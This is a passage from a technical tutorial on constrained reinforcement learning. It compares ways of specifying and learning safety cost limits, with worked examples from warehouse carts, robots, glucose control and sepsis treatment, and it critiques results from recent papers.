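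\text{Limit at every state:} &\quad c_t \le d \text{ at every step of every episode}
\end{aligned}
$$

The cost limit d is a total, a rate, a probability or a level, depending on the constraint. With α at 5%, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total cost over the worst 5% of episodes.

| Constraint | Harms it fits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | Wear, energy use, exposure to noise | Hides rare bad episodes |
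| Average rate | The same harms, when episodes vary in length | Hides rare bad episodes |
| Chance of any violation | Collisions and falls | Needs many episodes to estimate a small chance |
| CVaR | Harm that falls on a few episodes or patients | Uses only the worst episodes, and often lowers the reward |
| Expected peak | Force, pressure, temperature | Ignores how long the peak lasts |
| Limit at every state | Levels that nobody may exceed even once | Usually lowers the reward most, and may be impossible to meet |

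A sum is a sensible measure of wear and exposure because both accumulate. A cart's brake pads, for example, lose about the same thickness whether ten hard stops come in one hour or over a week. A sum suits collisions less well, because a cart that knocks someone down has done most of the harm in the first step of contact.

The average rate matters when an episode can end early. A walking robot that falls after 100 steps, 20 of them unsafe, has a total cost of 20, which meets a limit of 25 even though 20% of its steps were unsafe.

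Estimating how often rare events happen takes a lot of data. A policy with a 1% chance of a collision per episode has a 37% chance of having none in 100 episodes. CVaR at the 5% level also takes a lot of data, because it averages only the worst five of every 100 episodes.

The chance of any violation is hard to train on directly, but Wachi and colleagues give an upper bound for it, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. A designer can use ordinary software to limit that number to 0.01, which guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. This limit is too strict when unsafe steps come in runs. If 1% of episodes contain 14 unsafe steps each and the rest contain none, the expected number is 0.14, so the policy fails the 0.01 limit even though only 1% of episodes contain a violation.

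Limiting the cost at every state is equivalent to limiting the peak cost of every episode. A limit on the expected peak is weaker because it averages the peaks across episodes. Suppose a robot arm hits someone's chest with 500 newtons in one episode out of ten and touches nobody in the other nine. Its expected peak is 50 newtons, well under the 140 newtons that the standard for industrial robots allows for sustained pressure.

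Designers can also require the total to stay under the limit in every episode instead of on average. This suits a worker's daily noise exposure, because a quiet day doesn't undo the damage from a loud one. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this requirement into a limit on each step. The controller tracks how much of the limit is left, and no step's cost may exceed that amount. If the limit is 25 and the day's costs so far total 20, the next step's cost can be at most 5. They also report that constraints that must hold with certainty usually reduce the reward, and that the common software packages mostly cover constraints on sums.

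### Two glucose records with the same total

Suppose an insulin controller has a cost of 1 for each reading below 54 mg/dL and a limit of 1% of readings, the clinical target for most adults with diabetes. At 288 readings a day, that limit allows 2.88 low readings a day. One patient has two low readings every day, while another has none for six days and then fourteen in a row on the seventh.

| Over one week | Two low readings every day | Fourteen in a row once a week |
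|---|---|---|
| Share of readings below 54 | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| Average number per day | 2 | 2 |
| Days with any low reading | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Low readings on the worst day | 2 | 14 |
| Longest low period | About 10 minutes at most | About 70 minutes |

Both records meet the limit with the same total, but 70 minutes of very low glucose, perhaps during sleep, is much more dangerous than a few short dips. The daily chance of any violation wrongly ranks the second patient as safer, because that patient has only one bad day. A peak constraint on this binary cost can't distinguish the long episode from the short dips, because the highest cost in both records is 1. CVaR over the worst seventh of days separates the patients, giving 2 for the first and 14 for the second. Applying the 1% limit to each day also separates them, because 14 of the 288 readings on the second patient's bad day is 4.9%.

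A designer who has to use an expected sum can instead make the cost depend on duration. Let n be the current number of consecutive low readings, and let the cost be max(0, n − 2). Two low readings in a row then add no cost, while a run of fourteen adds 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78. The controller needs n in its state to distinguish a new dip from a long one. Clinicians should choose how many readings add no cost, which is 2 here only for illustration.

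### Averages over patients

The expectation in a constraint also averages over the patients the controller treats. Suppose nine patients have no readings below 54 and a tenth has 9% of readings there. The average is 0.9%, so the constraint is met even though the tenth patient spends about 130 minutes a day at a dangerous level. The average would be the same if all ten patients spent about 13 minutes a day below 54.

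This problem is worse in medicine than in a robot benchmark. The program resets a simulated robot after a bad episode, and the next episode may go well. The tenth patient, however, may respond unusually to insulin and would then keep having bad days.

The clinical target applies to each patient, so the constraint should too. If there is too little data to estimate each patient's rate, the designer can set a limit for each group of similar patients, or use CVaR over patients. In this example, the worst tenth of patients average 9%, which does not meet the target.

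### What discounting does to the limit

Many algorithms discount future costs, as they do rewards. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write their constraint with a discounted sum, a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If a policy incurs a cost of 1 on a share p of its steps, spread evenly, its discounted total is

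$$p\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t \;=\; p\,\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99} \;\approx\; 100\,p$$

With discounting, a limit of 25 therefore allows a cost on about a quarter of all steps. The same limit on the plain sum allows a cost on 2.5% of steps. To get 2.5% with discounting, the designer would have to set the limit to 2.5.

Discounting also gives late violations very little weight. A violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so about 150 violations around that step count as much as one at the start. A policy that is safe for 138 steps and then unsafe for the remaining 862 has a discounted total just under 25. Wachi and colleagues' shortcut fails here as well, since a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has a discounted count of only 0.0066.

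With a glucose reading every five minutes, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a cost every 5 hours and 45 minutes. A low reading twelve hours into an episode counts less than a quarter as much as one at the start, though the patient is in just as much danger.

Papers don't always make clear whether a cost is a discounted or an undiscounted sum. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) uses one symbol for both the discounted cost in its constraint and the average total cost it reports. Readers can sometimes work out which is meant from the value. One policy has a cost of 182, which must be an undiscounted sum because a discounted sum of binary costs can't exceed 100 with a factor of 0.99. Using an undiscounted sum for the constraint, or at least reporting it next to the discounted one, avoids the confusion.

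### Measuring the longest violation

Eckel and colleagues propose a metric for the difference between the two glucose records. They call it expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) and use it to judge how safely a controller explores during training:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{T_\tau}\right]$$

D is the batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates, m is the longest run of unsafe steps in an episode, and T is the episode's length. The reported results are averages over the worst 10% of batches in each third of training.

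The experiments covered five algorithms, with three runs each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and four versions of a simple custom task. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, where a robot circles inside a boundary, SAC-LB had a cost on fewer training steps than SAC-Lag (24% versus 33%), but it had longer runs of unsafe steps late in training. In the last third of training, its EMCC was 0.48 and SAC-Lag's was 0.21, which would mean runs of 240 and 105 unsafe steps in a 500-step episode. Both final policies were far over the limit of 25, with costs of about 120 and 182.

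Comparisons between other pairs of algorithms are less reliable because EMCC takes the worst episode in each batch, and some algorithms collected ten or twenty episodes per batch while others collected one. If one episode in twenty contains a long violation, a batch of one includes such an episode 5% of the time and a batch of ten 40% of the time. The algorithms with large batches therefore look worse even if their episodes are no more dangerous. Using the same number of episodes per batch for every algorithm would fix this.

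EMCC can also be low for an unsafe policy. In one version of the simple task, with 50 steps per episode and a limit of 5, the algorithm TRPO-Lag learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone. The crossing took nine steps, so its EMCC fell to 0.18 while its final cost was 9. SAC-LB ended with a cost of 0 but had an EMCC of 0.57 late in training. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost, which here would show that TRPO-Lag exceeded the limit. Neither metric would help with a collision that lasts one step.

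The same experiments included an algorithm trained on CVaR for the worst half of episodes. On the three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it had the lowest return of the five algorithms and still exceeded the limit each time, with average costs between 42 and 93. So a stricter constraint doesn't ensure that training will meet it. CVaR was more useful as a measurement. On a navigation task, the algorithm CPO had an average cost of 42.6 and a CVaR of 85.2 for the worst half. Since the CVaR is exactly double the average, the better half of the episodes must have had no cost.

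### Limiting the peak

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sum of costs is the wrong measure when one large violation can be catastrophic. It also shows that the usual Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, may not find the best policy when the constraint is on the peak cost.

In their example, a controller chooses between two actions at every step. The safe action earns 4 points, has no cost and ends the episode. The risky one earns 8 points, has a cost of 0.5 and lets the episode continue. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak may be at most 0.4. The last row of the table is an addition to their example.

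| Policy | Return | Expected peak | Episodes with a peak above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 80 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Always safe | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| At each step, risky with probability 0.8 | 25.7 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Always risky in 80% of episodes, always safe in the rest | 64.8 | 0.4 | 80% |

If the controller has to choose afresh at every step, as most neural-network policies do, the best it can do within the limit is 25.7. No value of λ achieves this, because the Lagrangian method produces a policy that is always risky when λ is below 152 and always safe when λ is above 152. A controller that may decide once per episode avoids this problem and can do much better, as the last row shows.

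The example also shows how weak a limit on the expected peak can be. Both policies that just meet the limit have a peak of 0.5 in 80% of episodes. If any peak above 0.4 were catastrophic, only the safe policy would be acceptable, and the return would be 4.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use a training method without an adjustable λ. Roughly, it trains the policy to lower the peak cost while the estimated peak is over the limit, and to raise the reward otherwise. They also vary gravity during training, a form of domain randomisation. In one test, a cart balances a pole and should stay within 1 unit of the centre. When they varied gravity four times as widely as in training, their method had a peak cost of zero, while a Lagrangian method broke the limit. In a second test, a simulated running robot had a limit on joint torque. Their method stayed within the limit and had the highest return. The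 Lagrangian method in that test was trained on the total cost rather than the peak, so part of the difference may come from the constraint and not the algorithm.

The cart test also sets its limit too high, which is an easy mistake to make. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre whenever that distance exceeds 1, and the limit on the peak cost is 2. A cart 1.9 units from the centre therefore meets the constraint even though it is well outside the safe region. The limit would have to be 1 to enforce the stated region.

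### Limits at every state

To respect a limit at every state, a controller has to look ahead. A car driving towards a wall at 30 m/s from 10 metres away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. *Safe Score Matching*, by Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), trains a network to estimate the worst violation that will follow from each state and action. Where the estimate suggests that the controller can stay safe, the controller pursues reward using only actions that keep it safe. Elsewhere, it tries to minimise the worst violation.

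That second rule is important in medicine because a patient may arrive with a glucose of 50, and no policy can then satisfy a lower limit of 54 at every state. The constraint has to specify what the controller should do when a patient is already outside the limit.

Li and colleagues compared their method with four others on two simulated robots with speed limits, training each method five times. CAL and ALGD cap the expected sum of costs at 25. RAC and RESPO, like their method, aim to meet a limit at every state. The costs below are the average number of steps over the speed limit per episode.

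| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |

The new method had almost no violations, and its reward was equal to or slightly below that of CAL and ALGD. Strict constraints usually reduce reward more than this. The loss may have been small here because a robot can run just under a speed limit and lose very little reward. It would probably be larger in a task that requires passing close to people.

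RAC has the same kind of constraint, but two of its five runs on HalfCheetah broke the speed limit at almost every step. A strict constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will obey it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurate the learned estimate is, and that they can't bound its error. Their analysis also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, which is not true of patients, and they leave tests on real robots to future work.

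### When training underestimates the cost

Most algorithms evaluate an action before the episode ends. They use a neural network, the cost critic, to estimate the total cost that will follow, and they update the policy using this estimate. Gao and colleagues argue that the estimates are systematically too low, and that this is a major reason policies exceed their cost limits during training.

Choosing the lowest of several noisy cost estimates biases the result downward. Suppose three actions each lead to a true future cost of 10, and the critic estimates 8, 10 and 12. An algorithm that minimizes estimated cost picks the first action, whose cost is underestimated by 2, even though the errors average to zero across all three actions. Later estimates build on earlier ones, so the error can spread.

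To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the critic's estimates in two constrained algorithms with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low in all the environments they show. Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a cost to states that resemble them. This added cost shrinks when the estimates become too high.

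Across eight main tasks with six runs each, MICE reportedly had far fewer violations at a similar return. Because the extra cost discourages the policy from approaching danger, it might reduce violations even if the original estimates were accurate. A further experiment partly addresses this by replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15. Returns were worse, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than 3. So adding caution everywhere doesn't explain the improvement, though caution near known hazards still might.

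A cost critic's estimate is weak evidence that a policy meets the limit, so the designer should run the finished policy and add up its actual costs.

### Deriving a limit from a standard or from current practice

If an external standard exists, the designer should start from it and keep its units, time period and population. The glucose target, 1% of one person's time, becomes a limit of 2.88 low readings per patient per day if the constraint uses a plain sum, or about 0.94 if it uses a discount factor of 0.99 over one day. Using 2.88 as the limit in the discounted constraint would allow about 3% of readings below 54 mg/dL, three times the target.

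Some standards or company policies set a tolerable number of injuries instead of a tolerable amount of hazard. The designer then has to calculate the hazard limit from the injury limit. For the cart, a limit of 3 close passes per shift came to about 0.03 injuries a year, so if company policy allows only 0.01, the limit has to be 1 close pass per shift.

If no standard exists, the designer can measure current practice. For the cart, the designer can fit the same sensors to human-driven carts and count close passes with the same cost function. If 40 shifts average 4 close passes with a standard deviation of 3, the true average is probably between about 3.1 and 4.9. With a limit of 3, the controller would have to do slightly better than the drivers. For sudden changes in vasopressor dose, the doctors' rate of 2.45% in the sepsis data described earlier could serve as a first limit. However, current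 practice may include avoidable harm, and a new policy may treat sicker patients than those in the records. People who know the work still have to decide whether the measured level is acceptable.

The limit used in training should usually be a little lower than the derived one, because the cost often ends above the limit after training. With a limit of 25, CAL ended at a cost of about 28 on both of Li and colleagues' tasks. If trial runs exceed their limit by up to 20%, a designer who needs a cost of at most 25 can train with a limit of about 21.

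### Testing how sensitive the result is

The simplest test is to train again with the limit somewhat higher and lower. For the cart, lowering the limit from 3 to 2 reduces output by two pallets per shift, while raising it to 4 increases output by only two-thirds of a pallet. The safety officer can use such figures to judge whether the limit is sensible. Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on one navigation task, with limits of 0, 15 and 25, and report that MICE adapted to all three.

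The assumptions behind the limit deserve the same treatment, because they are often less certain than the limit looks. If a close pass is ten times as likely to injure someone as the designer assumed, the derived limit for the cart falls from 1 per shift to 0.1, and the return falls from 4 pallets to 2.2. It is worth finding out more about how likely a close pass is to injure someone before choosing between limits of 1 and 1.5.

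Other checks need no new training if the designer has saved the cost and the raw readings at every step. A short program can recount the low glucose readings with a cut-off of 60 instead of 54, which shows how much the count could change if the sensor reads slightly high. It can also calculate the total, the longest run, the worst day and the worst patient for each candidate policy. If one policy has the lower total and another has the shorter runs, the clinicians should look at both sets of records before anyone chooses a policy.

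## Learning the cost from demonstrations, labels and preferences

Sometimes nobody can write down the cost function. A good driver may keep a sensible distance from people in an aisle without being able to say how that distance depends on speed, visibility and whether the person has noticed the cart. A program can instead estimate the cost from examples of good driving, from people's judgements of which episodes were safe, or from a description of the rule in ordinary language. None of these sources fully determines the cost, so each method adds its own assumptions.

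### Working out a rule from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers a constraint from expert demonstrations. The designer assumes that the reward is known and that the experts respect the constraint. If the experts keep passing up reward they could easily have had, the method attributes this to a constraint.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) illustrates the procedure with a robot that crosses a grid. The method first finds the best path without any constraint, which goes straight to the goal. The experts took a detour, so the method forbids the squares on the direct path that they never visited. It then finds the best path that avoids those squares and compares it with the demonstrations again, repeating the process until the policy reproduces the experts' path.

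To decide what to forbid, most methods use a maximum-entropy model, which treats experts as good but imperfect. The more reward a path earns, the more likely they are to take it:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

Here R(τ) is the total reward of path τ, and the sum covers all paths the constraint allows. A forbidden path has probability zero. The number β describes how reliably the experts pick the best path. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very large values they almost always choose the best one. The method then searches for the constraint under which the demonstrations are most likely.

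Suppose the warehouse cart can take three paths, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and experienced drivers always take the second. With β at 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Forbidden paths | First path (3 points) | Second path (2 points) | Third path (1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| First | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 1 | 0 |

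If no path is forbidden, the drivers' choice has a probability of only 0.24, so they would be unlikely to make it every time. Forbidding the first path raises the probability to 0.73. Forbidding only the third path barely raises it, because the drivers had little reason to take that path.

A real task has too many paths to list, so a neural network gives every step a number ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The value for a whole path is the product over its steps, and the cost is 1 − ζ. Fang and colleagues give the usual training rule, in which θ stands for the network's parameters:

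$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The first term makes the experts' paths more acceptable, and the second makes the current policy's paths less acceptable. In the example, the policy initially takes the first path 67% of the time and the third 9% of the time, so training pushes the first path towards "forbidden" about seven times as hard as the third. Once the policy behaves like the experts, the two terms cancel and the cost stops changing.

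### Four ways to infer the wrong rule

The constraint in the last row of the table fits the demonstrations perfectly, and it forbids everything the drivers didn't do. Training also tends towards this constraint. After training forbids the first path, the policy still takes the third path 27% of the time. The drivers never take it, so training starts to forbid it too.

One remedy is to require each new ban to improve the fit by some minimum amount. Forbidding the first path makes each demonstration about 3 times as likely, and also forbidding the third raises its likelihood by a further factor of only 1.4. If each ban has to improve the fit by a factor of 2, the method stops after the first ban. The assumed skill of the experts also matters. At β = 5, forbidding the first path raises the probability of the second from 0.007 to 0.993, so a second ban can barely improve the fit.

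A wrong reward causes a different error. Suppose the first path crosses a rough floor that rattles the goods, so the drivers value the path at 1.5 points, but the reward still gives it 3. The method then mistakes the drivers' ordinary preference for a safety rule. With the correct reward, the second path would have a probability of 0.51 even without a ban, and forbidding the first would improve the fit by a factor of only 1.4.

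In Fang and colleagues' sepsis data, the learned cost rose with abnormal readings that the reward left out. They see some benefit in this and conclude that a simple reward is enough if the cost makes up for its omissions. That may produce a good policy for the same task, but the cost then mixes safety with everything else the reward omits, so a limit on the cost no longer corresponds to an amount of harm.

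ICRL can also miss a harm that experts occasionally cause. If human drivers average four close passes per shift, a method that infers only strict bans must allow close passes, because they appear in the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues distinguish these strict bans, or hard constraints, from soft constraints, which permit some cost as long as the average stays under a limit. A soft constraint fits the drivers better, but the designer then needs to know or estimate the limit as well as the cost.

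Finally, the formula treats the whole path as the expert's choice, even when chance affects the outcome. A patient's response to a drug is partly random, so a lucky recovery can be mistaken for the result of a skilful decision. The survey therefore recommends the plain maximum-entropy model for deterministic environments. For other environments, it recommends a variant called maximum causal entropy, which considers only the randomness in the expert's own decisions. Fang and colleagues build on the plain version, although patients do not respond deterministically to treatment.

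### A cost learned from hospital records

The ICRL loop has to try out policies, which nobody can do on patients. Fang and colleagues' Constraint Transformer works entirely from records. For sepsis, they used the records of 14,313 patients for training and 6,275 for validation, all from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care at a Boston hospital.

The method lets the cost depend on a patient's history. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, reads the patient's measurements and doses up to each step and gives that step a cost. The same vasopressor dose can therefore have different costs for patients with different histories. A second layer decides how much each step counts:

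$$C(\tau) = \sum_t w_t\, c_t$$

The cost c_t depends only on what has happened so far, but the weight w_t depends on the whole record, so a morning dose can count for more or less once the afternoon's readings arrive. This dependence is fine for judging a finished record but makes the cost harder to use at the bedside.

Training also needs examples of bad treatment, but hospital records contain no such labels. Fang and colleagues generate these examples with a second model, trained on the same records to predict the doctor's action, the patient's response and the resulting reward. One of its inputs is the total future reward. To produce "violating" data, they set this input implausibly high, on the theory that a policy aiming for more reward than doctors achieve will break the rules that doctors follow. The model then generates ten steps (40 hours) of treatment, and the Constraint Transformer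 learns to assign a low cost to real records and a high cost to generated ones.

### How the learned cost compared with written ones

Fang and colleagues combined four constrained algorithms with four cost settings: no cost, a handwritten cost, a cost written by GPT-4, and the learned cost. The handwritten cost adds 1 for more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and another 1 for a vasopressor dose above 1 µg/kg/min. The GPT-4 cost keeps both limits and adds a penalty for sudden changes in the vasopressor dose.

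The scores below cover fluids and vasopressors together. Each score is the survival rate among the half of a patient sample whose recorded treatment was closest to the policy's advice. Chance alone would give 50%.

| Algorithm | No cost | Hand-written | Written by GPT-4 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0 | 49.4 | 50.7 | **56.2** |
| COptiDICE | 51.3 | 53.9 | 54.4 | **54.6** |
| BCQ-Lag | 49.4 | 53.7 | **57.9** | 54.5 |
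| CDT | 58.9 | 57.8 | 56.4 | **60.0** |

The learned cost scores highest with three algorithms, but its lead is clear only with VOCE. With COptiDICE and CDT, the lead is smaller than the variation between runs. With BCQ-Lag, the learned cost scores more than three points below GPT-4's cost. It also scores below GPT-4's cost on fluids alone and below the hand-written cost on vasopressors alone. With COptiDICE, it scores below the hand-written cost on fluids.

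The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of cost. CDT without a cost scored 58.9, higher than every combination that used another algorithm. With CDT, both written costs did worse than no cost, and the hand-written one led to a policy that gave almost no vasopressor. So this comparison gives some support to the learned cost but doesn't show that learning a cost is generally better than writing one.

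### Whether the learned cost measures danger

In the validation records, patients with a higher learned cost died more often, and the cost rose as organ-failure scores and lactate worsened. Without the weighting layer, the link with mortality disappeared. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. But a cost that measured only how ill the patients were would show the same correlations. A policy needs a cost that distinguishes better from worse treatment of the same patient.

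The generated data are also doubtful because nobody checked whether the "violating" treatments were harmful. Under the reward as printed, even a patient whose organ-failure score fell from 24 to 0 over three days would collect less than 10 points, so a target of 40 is impossible. A target of 1 is ordinary, since a patient who stays at a score of 4 exceeds it within five steps. If impossible targets produce dangerous treatment, the choice of target should matter a great deal. But when Fang and colleagues varied the target from 1 to 50, the resulting policy's score only ranged from 54.3 to 55.8, and scores varied by nearly 2 points between runs.

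The learned cost may therefore separate generated records from real ones, whether or not the treatment is dangerous. This would be easy because between 30% and 40% of the generated values for a patient's sex and for readmission were outside the valid range, which never happens in a clean record. A fairer test would remove such obvious differences and ask doctors to label a sample of the generated treatments.

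The method also assumes that the recorded care was optimal, both in avoiding danger and in earning reward. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. The records cover 2001 to 2012, and for much of that time many hospitals practised tight glucose control, which the NICE-SUGAR trial later linked to more deaths. A cost learned from such records would treat tight control as safe. Rare mistakes affect the learned cost less because good decisions outnumber them, but the method could not distinguish a mistake that most doctors made from a rule they followed.

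The survey gives two reasons to learn a cost from the recorded care rather than train a policy to copy it, which would seem simpler if that care were optimal: small copying errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions, and a copied policy is hard to transfer to a new environment. Both points are fair, though the second favors learning a cost only if that cost transfers to the new environment.

### Turning labels for whole episodes into a cost for each step

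People can often recognise a violation that they can't define. They can also do so when no expert can demonstrate the task, for instance because a robot arm's joints differ from a human arm's. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use such judgements in Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The policy acts for a while, an evaluator watches some of its episodes, and the program updates the cost and then the policy.

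The evaluator divides each episode into segments and labels a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. This is much less work than labelling each step, but the program then has to infer which steps were unsafe. Training becomes unstable on long segments if the program calculates a segment's chance of being safe in the obvious way, by multiplying the chances for its steps. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, for example, the product for the whole episode is only 0.7%.

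RLSF uses a cruder rule that works better. Every step receives the label of its segment, and a network learns to predict these labels. With unlimited data, its estimate of the chance that a step is safe would be

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts n are how often the step occurs in safe and in unsafe segments. The step's cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise. Here is how it might work for the cart:

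| Step | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | Estimate | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty aisle | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Approaching the crowded bay | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Passing within a metre of a person | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The approach to the bay is harmless, but it usually comes shortly before a close pass, so the method marks it as unsafe. The dangerous step never appears in a safe segment, so the method always assigns it the right cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost is therefore never below the true cost, and that a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets the limit on the true cost.

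The proof requires the labelled data to contain every possible step, the labels to be correct, and the network to reach the ideal estimate. A few wrong labels won't necessarily undo the guarantee, because a dangerous step keeps its cost as long as most of the segments containing it are labelled "unsafe". But if the evaluator misses crouching people more than half the time, passing close to them gets a cost of 0. For a step that isn't in the data, the network has to extrapolate, and its estimate can be too low.

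Shorter segments reduce the overestimate, and one-step segments remove it, but both need far more labels. In seven of the simulated tasks, one label per episode was enough, and in one of these the method used only about 890 labelled episodes. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step for the driving tasks and the tasks with small obstacles. One obstacle task took about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which a person labelling one step per second would need three months to label without a break.

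A script that knew the true cost supplied the labels, not a person. Under these conditions RLSF did well. In the same obstacle task, its return was 24.7 at a cost of 35, with a limit of 40, while the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost had a return of 26.2. In a task where a simulated car circles inside a boundary, RLSF learned from labels on whole episodes and got about two-thirds as much reward as the algorithm that knew the cost. Chirra and colleagues recovered some of the lost reward by raising the cost limit, but a designer who doesn't know the true cost can't tell how far to raise it.

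To save labels, RLSF requests them only for episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. With about 1,950 queries, this led to better policies than other ways of choosing 2,000 episodes. However, if the learned cost is too high somewhere, the policy stays away and never collects the labels that would correct it. If the cost is too low, the policy goes there and collects those labels. Such visits are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine they are real violations.

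### Learning from comparisons

It can be easier to say which of two episodes was safer than to judge each one separately. The Bradley–Terry model converts such comparisons into costs:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))}}$$

If the second episode's cost is 2 higher than the first's, people should prefer the first about 88% of the time. Only the difference between the costs matters, so comparisons alone don't show whether either episode is within the limit. Methods of this kind also have people label each episode as acceptable or not, and shift the costs so that the limit is 0.

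Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that costs learned with the Bradley–Terry model are systematically too low. True costs often have a long tail, because a robot that hits one obstacle tends to keep incurring costs. The model only needs to rank episodes correctly, and it can do that while assigning the worst ones far too low a cost.

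Suppose three of the cart's shifts have no close passes and a fourth has 100. The average is 25, which exceeds the limit of 20. A preference model that sets the limit at zero might assign a cost of −1 to each of the first three shifts and +2 to the fourth. These costs rank the shifts correctly and put each one on the right side of the limit, but their average is −0.25, so the constraint appears to be met.

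Their method, PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), adds a "dead zone", which means that training pushes the cost of an unsafe episode above some positive number δ instead of just above 0. At a cost of 2, the push is about 0.12 without a dead zone and 0.27 with δ = 1. If this raised the bad shift to +4, the average would become +0.25 and the violation would show. Another term rewards the network for spreading out its costs, which gives the policy a clearer signal.

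The method outperformed its rivals on three navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. Each cell gives the return, then the true cost:

| Task (cost limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

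The ordinary model exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, as expected from the argument about long tails. But on a walking task with a speed limit, it stayed just within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL.

RLSF looks much worse here than in its own paper. Li and colleagues suggest that the costs it learned from segments were too high, whereas Chirra and colleagues had labelled every step in the goal and push tasks. The limits and other settings also differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a designer who can't label individual steps should expect a very cautious policy.

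The theory behind the dead zone proves that the learned costs have a heavier tail than they would without it, but not that they match the true costs. In the experiments, δ = 1 worked well, 0.1 was too small and 2 made the policy overcautious. The program also adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. In the four-shift example, both shares are already 25% when the average is wrong, so this adjustment would leave δ unchanged.

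PbCRL also needs new labels while the policy trains. With only the comparisons people made before training, the cost in the goal task was 22.7, above the limit of 20. Li and colleagues assume that feedback is consistent and free of noise. But doctors who compare two treatments will often disagree, sometimes because one of them knows something that isn't in the record.

### Costs written by language models

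Many offline datasets contain no violations because a person stops the robot just before it hits something. The last recorded state looks safe, even though the robot would have crashed without the intervention. A policy trained on such data can't learn which states are dangerous. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) supply this missing information with a written description of the rule.

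PROCO gives a language model the meaning of each variable, the safety rule in plain words and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. The language model writes a cost function, and a program checks that the function flags every example in a small set of known violations (at most 100) and that the share of the safe data it flags falls within a range set by the designer. If the function fails either check, the language model gets a report of the errors and tries again.

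For the cart, the rule might require one metre of clearance, and the first attempt at a function might require two. If that function flags 30% of safe steps and the designer accepts 5% to 10%, the next attempt might require 1.3 metres.

PROCO then learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to simulate what would have happened next, and keeps the simulated runs that end in a violation. From these runs it learns which states are safe now but lead to a violation later. The extra strictness helps because the simulation reaches the enlarged unsafe region sooner, before its errors have built up.

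A function that flags all of 100 known violations could still miss up to 3% of violations, even if the 100 were a random sample. They are more likely to come from a few similar incidents, in which case the function could miss more. The set of known violations is also optional, and if no attempt passes both checks, the method uses the best one it has. The designer must still judge how cautious to be when setting the acceptable range for flagged safe data, which is part of the decision the language model was supposed to take over.

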